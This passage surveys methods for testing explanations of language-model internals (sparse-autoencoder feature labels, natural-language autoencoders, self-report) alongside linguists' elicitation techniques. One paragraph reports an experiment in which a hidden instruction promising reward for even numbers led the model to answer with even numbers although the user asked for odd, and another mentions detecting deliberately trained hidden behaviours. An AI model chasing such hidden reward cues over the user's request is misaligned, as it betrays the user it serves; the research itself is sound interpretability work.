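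The word for using "like" a lot is the exception. It resembles *bachelor* in that Gemma used it as intended but explained it badly. Gemma defined it as calling for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone", and gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". This is probably because each new token had to start from the numbers of an existing word. This one started from "single", and Gemma seems to have defined that word instead. The word for wrong answers also started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini".

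The definition does mention using "like", but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added this because Gemma wrote "like" so often in its answers. If so, some of the 32% came from Gemini's observation of those answers and not from Gemma's own account of the word.

A definition can also score highly when its meaning differs from that of the training examples. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors. Under Gemma's definition, which scored 127%, the response should be a random word, a string of characters or a refusal to engage. Plug-in evaluation checks only the quality that the researchers chose to measure, and a grader who rates only how wrong an answer is will give both kinds of answer high marks.

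In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the one-sentence word. Gemma falsely said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. A bad explanation of a word can therefore still work as an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work for models but seem unrelated to people. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers somewhat more flattering. The name may be a little strong for "lack", since a person asked for a lack answer might also guess that it should be short.

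### From a feature to a phrase

Researchers have also trained models to put internal activity into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for the features of a sparse autoencoder in *SAEVerbalizer*. They added a feature's direction to the activity of a Gemma 3 model, as in an intervention, while the model read a fixed request for an explanation. The model then produced a short phrase, such as "lively atmosphere". To teach the model this task, they trained its later layers on up to 48,000 features that already had labels.

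They scored the system on features it hadn't seen in training. A judge model decided whether each phrase agreed with the feature's existing label. The best version's phrases agreed with the label for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of features in three test sets, compared with at most 2.5% before training.

But the existing labels were the usual provisional, model-written descriptions, and SAEVerbalizer has learned to predict those, including their mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a phrase is correct. In one case the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the system produced "forever". The feature was consistently most active on the word "forever", so the new phrase was more accurate than the label it was supposed to match. The agreement score also doesn't measure whether a phrase predicts how the feature is used. To test that, researchers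 would have to use the phrase to predict which new passages activate the feature, or what the model writes when the feature is amplified.

### From activity to paragraphs

A natural-language autoencoder describes the whole of a model's activity at one token and one layer, rather than a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model receives the list of numbers and writes a few short paragraphs. A second copy reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. The score compares its error with the error from always guessing the average list:

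score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt list) / (average squared error of the average list)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and these autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, says the researchers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly whether the explanation itself is accurate.

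Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify something without describing it correctly. In 1966, the philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about people. If someone at a party asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?", the listener may know which man they mean even if his glass contains water.

In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The autoencoder's explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but together they show that the passage gives someone's real name, and two of the surnames look a little like Grizzell.

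An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) supports the objection. Before reconstruction training, the copy that writes the explanations needs examples to imitate. Claude normally supplies them by guessing what a model might be thinking about at some point in a text. Zhang and Turner had Claude write false statements instead, and trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B from these. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained from normal guesses, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This may be partly because the false examples still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for the reconstruction.

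The normal autoencoder wasn't much better, with only 7.6% of its statements plausible at the end of training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a similar check. Its statements about a text's theme held up 64% of the time, but those about named people or things held up only 28% of the time, and those about details 24%.

Further training does not seem to reduce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, and in each, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the statements. Yet a model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. *On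 the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blank et al., 2026) cites a similar result from a related system by Chalnev. In that system, descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the procedure was working, not that the descriptions were good.

These checks compare the explanations with the model's input text. A statement that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, which may be planning ahead or drawing a conclusion. The three invented names are errors either way, but the error rates don't exactly measure how often the explanations are wrong about the model's activity.

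Interventions come closer to testing what an explanation predicts. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activity at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited explanations into activity and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

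In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the difference to the model's activity, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the model drew the same conclusion from "penalty" that a person would. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

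Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply act like a sentence in the prompt announcing a penalty. This is a real limit of the method, because the experiment tests how well the second copy turns words into activity, and an edit could succeed even if most of the original explanation were false.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help to predict new behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

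The researchers collected many such cases and, for each one, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could also consult a natural-language autoencoder, the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of the three improved its predictions. This held for both models under study, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

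This is compatible with the finding that explanations carry a lot of information. Lek and colleagues' reader had only the explanation, whereas Opus already had the conversation and needed information about what caused the behaviour. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The test is also harder than asking what a word or feature stands for, because a tool could identify a concept correctly without showing what the model will do with it.

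Self-report is attractive mainly because it takes little effort and nobody has to know in advance what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Few people would have thought to build a probe for that. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the autoencoders, weakened this argument somewhat by finding that Opus could guess the cause in each of four published cases, including this one, from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools have been more useful for finding hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because the explanations then mention things that appear nowhere in the conversation.

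The main objection to self-report is that a model can produce a plausible explanation from what it has learned about people and other models, without any access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this by training models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases. But when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The models had learned from the examples and had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Some earlier experiments in a narrower setting did find such an advantage, so the question is still open.

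Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict what would happen, but they misled stronger ones because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Researchers can still check such predictions by making the edit and running the prompt again.

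## Minimal pairs and near misses

Because the researchers renamed the two inputs of randomNum and changed nothing else, they could attribute the change in Gemma's answers to the names. Linguists call two cases that differ in exactly one respect a minimal pair. The textbook examples involve sounds, such as "pat" and "bat", which differ only in their first consonant. English speakers hear them as two different words, so the difference between *p* and *b* matters in English. The method also works for meaning, but then a linguist has to control both the sentence and the situation.

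### Changing the sentence or the situation

One kind of semantic minimal pair keeps the situation fixed and changes the wording. Matthewson gives an example from Gitksan, which has a plain future, *dim*, and a progressive future, *yukw dim*, roughly like "I'll" and "I'm going to". The consultant imagined a potluck host who hoped somebody would offer to bring fry bread. A reply with *dim* worked as an offer. The consultant rejected the reply with *yukw dim*, explaining that the speaker would only be telling the host what they were going to do. Unlike "pat" and "bat", the two replies differ in more than one element, because adding *yukw* also predictably changes the agreement markers.

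The other kind of minimal pair keeps the sentence and changes the situation. The Gitksan word *gat* indicates that the speaker learned something from a report. In one situation, Florence said yesterday that she would go riding later that day, and in the other, she said that she had already gone. Speakers accepted the same *gat* sentence, translated as "Florence went riding yesterday", in both situations, so the report can come before or after the ride. A pair that speakers judge the same way is also useful, because it lets the linguist remove a condition from the hypothesis.

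Adding some words or suffixes hardly ever makes a sentence unacceptable. Berthelin (2020), in *Semantic elicitation*, describes the suffix *niq* in North Slope Iñupiaq, a language of northern Alaska. Speakers usually accepted a sentence with *niq* in the same situations as the sentence without it, so Berthelin asked them to choose between the two. In one story, Aalak has told Niayuk that Simik can drive, and the next day he sees Simik crash while parking. The consultant chose "He can't drive a car" with *niq*, because "it turns out" that Simik is a bad driver. When asked about other pairs, consultants said that *niq* affirms something further, or that a father would use it to brag about his crawling baby to somebody close. Linguists need to test more pairs to find out which of these explanations describes the suffix.

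### What a sentence entails, suggests and takes for granted

Matthewson gives three English examples that sound odd for different reasons: "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later", a mother of three saying "I have two", and a father saying "He smiled again" at his newborn's first smile.

"Jane ate all the cookies" entails that she left none, meaning that if the first statement is true, the second must be too. It contradicts the statement that she saved two. When a mother says "I have two" about her children, she only suggests that she has no more than two, because people expect her to give the full number. Linguists call this an implicature. "He smiled again" presupposes, or takes for granted, that he has smiled before.

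Linguists use two standard tests to separate these. In the first, they add a denial of the conclusion to the sentence and check whether the result is a contradiction. In the second, they turn the sentence into a question and check whether the listener would still draw the conclusion.

| Sentence | Conclusion | With a denial added | As a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane ate all the cookies | She left none | Contradiction | Conclusion disappears |
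| I have two children | No more than two | Fine: "I have two, in fact three" | Conclusion disappears |
| He smiled again | He had smiled before | Contradiction | Conclusion remains |

Someone who asks "Did he smile again?" still assumes that he smiled before, whereas "Did Jane eat all the cookies?" leaves open whether any are left.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model draws human conclusions from a word should run both tests. A model might infer from "I have two" that the speaker has exactly two children, as people do, but then treat "I have two, in fact three" as a contradiction, as if "exactly two" were part of the word's meaning.

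### One meaning or several

"Bat" has two meanings, the animal and the club. "Cousin" has one general meaning that covers men and women. Both words apply to two sorts of thing, so a list of examples doesn't distinguish them. Linguists again use two tests:

- **Contradiction.** "That's a bat, but it isn't a bat" sounds like a riddle, but it can be true of a cricket bat. "Ann is my cousin, but she isn't my cousin" can't be true.
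- **Shared reading.** "Ann has a bat, and so does Ben" means two animals or two clubs, and one of each is a joke. "Ann is my cousin, and so is Ben" is perfectly normal.

Before applying either test, a linguist has to find out whether the word has the second use at all. In Uummarmiutun, a related Inuktut dialect of north-western Canada, *lla* means "can". At least 36 languages use one word both for what somebody is able or allowed to do and for what may be the case, so Berthelin checked *lla* for the second use with a story in which two people visit a friend's house and find it empty. The consultant was asked whether one of them could say "He could move" with *lla* to mean that perhaps he has moved. She shook her head. The sentence would be used to tell somebody that he could move out. If she had accepted it, Berthelin would still have had to decide whether *lla* has two meanings or one broad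 one, as with the Koryak verb *ivək*.

The same choice arises when an internal feature is active on several things. If the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is also active on other bridges, a single label such as "famous bridges" might cover everything, but a feature active on both bridges and recipes probably needs two. *SAGE* (2025) criticises the usual labelling procedure for giving only one explanation per feature, and its own procedure tests and revises several at once. For the same reason, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, give explanations separate components, and refine them step by step through a branching search.

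The linguists' tests don't apply directly to features, because researchers can't put a feature into a sentence with "and so does Ben". They can instead test the feature on new members of the supposed category. A feature should be active on an obscure bridge in Portugal if it responds to bridges in general, but not if it responds only to two or three particular bridges.

One concept can also be divided between two features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma 2 for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they train a probe on the best single feature and then on the best two. If adding the second feature clearly improves detection of tokens starting with L, they count the concept as split. They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because sometimes one "starts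 with L" feature is more useful and sometimes two are.

### Testing a label

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features with wrong labels. One was labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, but none of the texts the researchers generated from that label activated it. It turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. The other was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the wrong label fitted the examples.

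Generating texts from a label can show that the label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. If a feature is labeled "Dart" but responds to all programming languages, it will still be active on texts about Dart. The researcher therefore needs counterexamples of both kinds, texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature and texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined a neuron labelled "days of the week". A neuron is a single number in a model's activity, and researchers often labelled neurons before sparse autoencoders became common. This one was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

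Suppose a researcher tests a feature with this label on 100 texts and gets these invented results:

| | Text names a day | Text names no day |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 20 | 5 |
| Feature inactive | 30 | 45 |

Precision is the share of the active cases that fit the label: 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%. Recall is the share of the cases fitting the label in which the feature is active: 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%. The F1 score, a common summary of the two, is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.53, and is high only if both are high.

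Precision depends heavily on which non-examples the researcher chooses. Suppose the 50 texts without a day all name a month instead, and the feature is active on 30 of them. Precision falls to 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%, although the feature hasn't changed. Random texts are easy to tell from texts that name a day, so the researcher learns little from them about where the feature's boundary lies.

Researchers have therefore started to look for near misses. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi choose sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model describes each feature and a different model uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The texts that do not activate the feature include up to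 50 chosen at random and up to 50 that activate another feature with a similar direction.

Huang and colleagues' study shows why easy tests mislead. Steven Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the cases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases on which the neurons were active. (They call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here, because they score the label as a prediction about the neuron.)

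The original scoring used ten texts per neuron, five that strongly activated it and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a share *n* of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If one text in 10,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.05%. The wrong label would almost always get a perfect score.

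Some labels are also too vague to score. One of the GPT-4 labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". "Specifically" might exclude question marks or might only suggest that periods are the most common case. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". *DECODE* (2026) notes that different labelling models often give contradictory explanations of the same feature. Precise labels can fail because of small errors. *FADE* (2025) points out that larger autoencoders have narrower features, so a slightly inaccurate description may no longer activate the feature at all.

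A high interpretability score may mean that a description predicts a feature's activity quite well, but it is weak evidence that training found a meaningful feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with ones in which the researchers had fixed either the directions or the activation patterns at random values. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the partly random ones scored 0.87.

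### Cases that a feature misses

Low recall is easy to overlook, because researchers usually start from passages on which the feature is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for it without using labels. They gave 15 passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

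The new passages might have been bad imitations, so people compared 62 of the failed ones with the original examples, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Most of the features tested did well, but Tian and colleagues had excluded most features of this large autoencoder, including rare ones and those that needed a long context, and they acknowledge that this may favour simple features.

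Chanin and colleagues explain one way such gaps arise. A feature in Gemma 2 seems to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. In one list of S words, it was active on every word except "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The model can spell "short", and a probe can read the word's first letter from the model's activity.

The cause is the pressure to keep few features active. Let *d*ₛ be the direction for "starts with S" and *d*ₛₕₒᵣₜ the direction for everything else about the word "short". An autoencoder can rebuild the activity in two ways:

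- with two active features, whose directions are *d*ₛ and *d*ₛₕₒᵣₜ
- with one active feature, whose direction is *d*ₛ + *d*ₛₕₒᵣₜ

The result is the same, but the second way uses one fewer feature, so training favours it. The "short" feature absorbs the first letter, and the general feature stays inactive on "short". In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder recovered every feature correctly when the features occurred independently. Absorption appeared when they made one feature occur only with another. They also found it in every autoencoder they tested on a real language model, including hundreds that other people had released.

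People do something similar with words. Someone whose mother is at the door says "my mother is here", not "my parent is here". Speakers would readily agree that a mother is a parent, and they avoid the general word only because a more specific one is available. A linguist who only recorded what people say might wrongly conclude that "parent" excludes mothers.

Researchers can't ask a feature for that agreement, so Chanin and colleagues intervened. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter of "short". When they removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along "starts with S" and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared. The label "short" therefore describes what activates the feature but leaves out part of what the feature does. Someone who relied on the other feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short"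 without any warning. A similar miss would matter more with a feature labelled "deception".

### Supposed reasoning features

Several studies have reported features for reasoning, usually because they are more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions contain a lot of words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to these words.

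They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remain active on paraphrases of the reasoning. They applied these conditions in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, each time starting with the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

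First, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. They measured the change as the difference in average activity divided by the standard deviation, and counted 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. Between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small effect, depending on the combination. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% showed a large one, so "driven by a few tokens" fairly describes many of these features but is too strong for some.

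For each feature that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, which counted if the feature's activity exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of strongly activating reasoning, which counted if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as genuine. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

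This is good evidence against the simple labels, because the same feature fails in both directions. But it doesn't show the features' precision or recall. A feature with 90% precision and recall might still fail against an opponent who can keep trying, and so might a person sorting passages into reasoning and non-reasoning. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict and add that a model may spread reasoning over many features.

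A later result suggests that the type of autoencoder is part of the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a near-miss pair for backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" contains backtracking but no "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" but no backtracking. They trained some autoencoders on the average activity over a stretch of text instead of on single tokens. After they removed the typical cue words, one of these still detected backtracking with 66% recall, compared with under 5% for two token-level autoencoders. So the model's activity contained information about backtracking that didn't depend on those words, and the token-level features mostly missed it.

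### Interventions as minimal pairs

An intervention serves as a minimal pair for testing how a model uses a feature. The researcher runs the same prompt twice and changes one feature the second time. To switch a feature off, the researcher sets the strength α in *h′* = *h* + α*d* to minus the feature's activity. Since nothing else has changed, any difference in the output comes from the feature. But removing almost anything may change the output a little, so the researcher also needs a comparison.

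Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared matched pairs of features. They switched off a feature whose direction promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and measured the change in the raw score of its top token. Then they did the same with a comparison feature that promoted no coherent group, but came from the same layer, was active at the same point in the text and had a matching size. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

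This careful comparison tests only a modest prediction. Liu and Deng had chosen each feature because its direction points towards those tokens, so removing it was likely to affect the tokens' scores. To show that a feature stands for cold, a researcher would have to predict something further, such as whether removing it changes the model's answer about whether milk will keep.

Huang and colleagues tested that kind of prediction. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons stand for the year, then giving them the values they have in "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons the researchers chose using GPT-4's labels did no better than random ones, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how well their activity matched the relevant words did much better still, so the poor results were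 at least partly due to the labels. Even with these neurons, the researchers had to change hundreds at once, and they found no task in which changing a single one was enough.

Interventions can also help choose between labels. The inputs that activate the Golden Gate feature suggest a broad label, but the effect of amplifying the feature fits the narrow one better. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a score based on a feature's effects and found that it could explain features that methods based on activating text had missed.

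A failed prediction counts against a label only if the prediction was specific. Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B to twice their normal maximum and tested the model on difficult science questions. Its score fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. They describe the changes in their steering tests as minimal or harmful, though the last two drops are clearly not minimal. But amplifying a genuine reasoning feature that much might also do damage, so the drops are very weak evidence for or against the label. Ma and colleagues also treat steering as an unreliable test.

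A researcher must also decide how many pairs are enough. One who keeps testing pairs until the result looks convincing will sometimes be misled by chance. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a statistical test for paired interventions that accounts for this. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence that the model depends on the feature, and the researcher can stop at any point without raising the risk of a false positive.

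## Mapping words onto pictures and colours across languages

A minimal pair tests one distinction, which the linguist must already suspect. To chart a whole area of vocabulary, such as the colour words, linguists show speakers a fixed series of pictures, clips or colour chips, called a stimulus set, and ask what they would call each one. If speakers of many languages name the same items, linguists can also compare how the languages group them, which is known as semantic typology.

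The method avoids some of the problems of translation. The linguists studying Koryak could not be sure how their consultants understood the Russian verb for "say". A linguist who shows a speaker a drawing of a cup on a table at least knows what the speaker is looking at.

### Building and using a stimulus set

Majid (2012), in *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, advises starting from a definite question. For example, some languages have a grammatical form for "a few", between the forms for "two" and "many", and a linguist might ask whether it means exactly four, whether it can include two, and what the largest number it covers is. The linguist can then draw different quantities of various objects, ask speakers to describe each drawing, and see where they switch from one form to the next.

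For a larger domain, the linguist has to choose which properties to vary. People can distinguish millions of colours, too many to test. The standard set has 330 chips, evenly spaced in hue and lightness, each as vivid as its hue and lightness allow. It leaves out most dull colours, as well as texture and shine, which matter for colour words in some languages. Session length also limits how many items the linguist can test. Majid estimates that a speaker needs about 15 minutes to name 60 items. In longer sessions, people get bored and may start repeating the same few answers.

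Speakers also need practice items, because they may misread a drawing. One widely used drawing shows an apple inside a ring. Somebody who takes the ring for a plate will say that the apple is *on* it. A linguist who looked only at the answers might then conclude that the language treats this scene differently from other languages, when the speaker had misread the drawing.

Majid recommends collecting names before asking for any judgments about them. William Labov had people name drawings of cups, mugs and similar containers, and the names they gave formed a very regular pattern. When he asked directly whether a drawing could be called a cup or a mug, the answers were much less regular. Researchers can also get natural descriptions from a game in which two speakers sit on either side of a screen with identical sets of pictures. One describes a picture and the other has to find it.

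Afterwards, the linguist sets aside answers that don't address the question asked, such as "the table is under the cup" for a drawing meant to show where the cup is. The linguist then groups the items that received the same word, which gives the word's extension within the set. Majid recommends using statistics to compare these groups across speakers and languages, since people easily see patterns that aren't there.

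The anthropologist John Lucy objects that the researcher, not the speakers, decided these items belong together. In Arrernte, an Australian language, colour words belong grammatically to a larger class of words for surfaces. But when Arrernte speakers heard a colour word and had to say the first word that came to mind, they overwhelmingly answered with another colour word, so colour words do form a group for them, even though the grammar doesn't mark it.

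The linguist Anna Wierzbicka objects that a picture can't show values, motives or relationships. Majid replies that people read these into very simple pictures. Students who watched a short film of moving triangles and circles mostly described it as a love triangle. So a clip can suggest jealousy, but a researcher still can't be sure that speakers of two languages saw the same jealousy in it. Majid treats stimulus sets as a supplement to texts and questions.

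### Colours, positions and broken things

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay used colour chips to compare colour words across languages. They proposed that languages add colour words in a fairly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then the rest. The later World Color Survey collected names for 330 chips from speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies.

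The survey also shows how much speakers of one language can disagree. Agarabi, in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, in Côte d'Ivoire, both have six main colour categories. Dyimini has a clear category for blue, but Agarabi speakers agree much less about theirs. Some speakers of Culina, in Peru and Brazil, have a word for green that a linguist would miss by recording only the most common name for each chip.

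The standard picture set for spatial words is 71 drawings that Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson made in 1992, showing scenes such as a cup on a table, a fish in a bowl and a ring on a finger. Linguists use them to test how wide a range of scenes words for "in" and "on" can cover. Stephen Levinson, Sérgio Meira and colleagues (2003) used the drawings to compare nine unrelated languages and found no set of spatial categories that all nine shared. Still, each language's words covered compact groups of similar scenes, and certain kinds of scene tended to have their own word. English speakers say that a ring is on a finger and a phone is on the wall, while Korean speakers often use a verb meaning "fitted on" for the ring and one meaning "hanging" for the phone.

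To study verbs, Jürgen Bohnemeyer, Bowerman and Penelope Brown made short clips of people cutting and breaking things. They also included opening and peeling, related events they chose by looking at the mistakes children make with cutting and breaking verbs. Majid, James Boster and Bowerman (2008) analysed descriptions of the clips in 28 languages. Largely the same differences between events mattered across the languages. The most important was how predictable the point of separation is, which distinguishes slicing a carrot from smashing a plate with a hammer. The languages differed in how many verbs they had for these events and in where the boundaries between the verbs fell.

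In all three domains languages differ, but within limits. "The human concept" of *on* or *blue* is therefore often a range, and anyone who tests a model against it has to say which language is the standard. The spread among speakers of that language then gives a yardstick. Suppose 20 Spanish speakers name a drawing, and 12 say *sobre* ("on") while 8 say *en* ("in, on or at"). A model that says *sobre* agrees with 60% of them, and one that says *en* agrees with 40%. A randomly chosen speaker would agree with the other 19 about 49% of the time on average, so 40% is not a bad score for one drawing. (Whether agreement in naming could ever settle what a word refers to is a separate, philosophical question.)

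### Colour words as a compromise

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, suggest that unrelated languages group colours in similar ways because every colour vocabulary is a compromise between simplicity and precision. If a language had one word for all colours, its vocabulary would be as simple as possible, but a listener could not tell from the word which colour was meant. Naming each chip separately would be precise but would make the vocabulary very complex.

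In their model, a speaker looks at a chip and gets a slightly blurred impression of it, spread over the neighbouring colours. The blur is a bell curve in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances between nearby colours roughly match how different they look. She then chooses a word, and the listener works out which colours she probably saw. A vocabulary is the full list of probabilities *q*(*w*|*m*), meaning how likely she is to choose word *w* when she has impression *m*. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

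*F*ᵦ[*q*] = *I*(*M*;*W*) − β *I*(*W*;*U*)

*M* is the speaker's impression, *W* is the word and *U* is the colour. The first term, complexity, is how many bits of information the word carries about her impression. The second, accuracy, is how many bits it carries about the colour. The number β sets how much accuracy counts relative to complexity.

Suppose a language has one word for green and blue, and splitting it into two would add 0.5 bits of complexity. For the languages in the survey, the best-fitting β was about 1.03 on average. At that value, the split lowers *F* only if it adds more than 0.5/1.03, or about 0.485 bits, of accuracy. A split can add that much if the colours look clearly different, but not if they look almost the same, because the speaker's impressions of them then overlap and the extra word gives the listener little information about which one the speaker saw.

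As β increases, the best vocabulary gains new categories, roughly in Berlin and Kay's order. Near the value of β where a category appears, the model predicts that a region of colours will have no clear name, much like blue in Agarabi.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also checked that the formula doesn't give nearly every vocabulary a good score. For each language, they made 39 false versions by shifting the whole pattern of names along the hues, so that a word for red might cover oranges instead. The real vocabulary scored better than all 39 in 93% of languages, and better than most of them in the rest. This is strong evidence because the false versions kept the same number of words and the same pattern.

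The account clearly fails on one prediction, that yellow should be the first colour to get its own category. Languages with very few colour words instead have words for dark, light and red. The calculation also depends on how often people want to mention each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data itself. To guard against circularity, they made the estimate from some languages and tested the account on others. Assuming instead that people mention all colours equally often made the fit worse, but the languages still came fairly close to the optimum.

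Efficiency doesn't guarantee that a colour vocabulary resembles a human one. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking random chips as the centres of categories. These tended to be more efficient than the real languages, yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the survey. They then simulated generations of small neural networks that learned colour names from their predecessors and used them to communicate. The resulting vocabularies were much more human-like, and most runs with three words produced vocabularies that resembled those of real three-word languages. Learning without communication tended to make the vocabularies too simple, and communication without generations of learners made them too complex.

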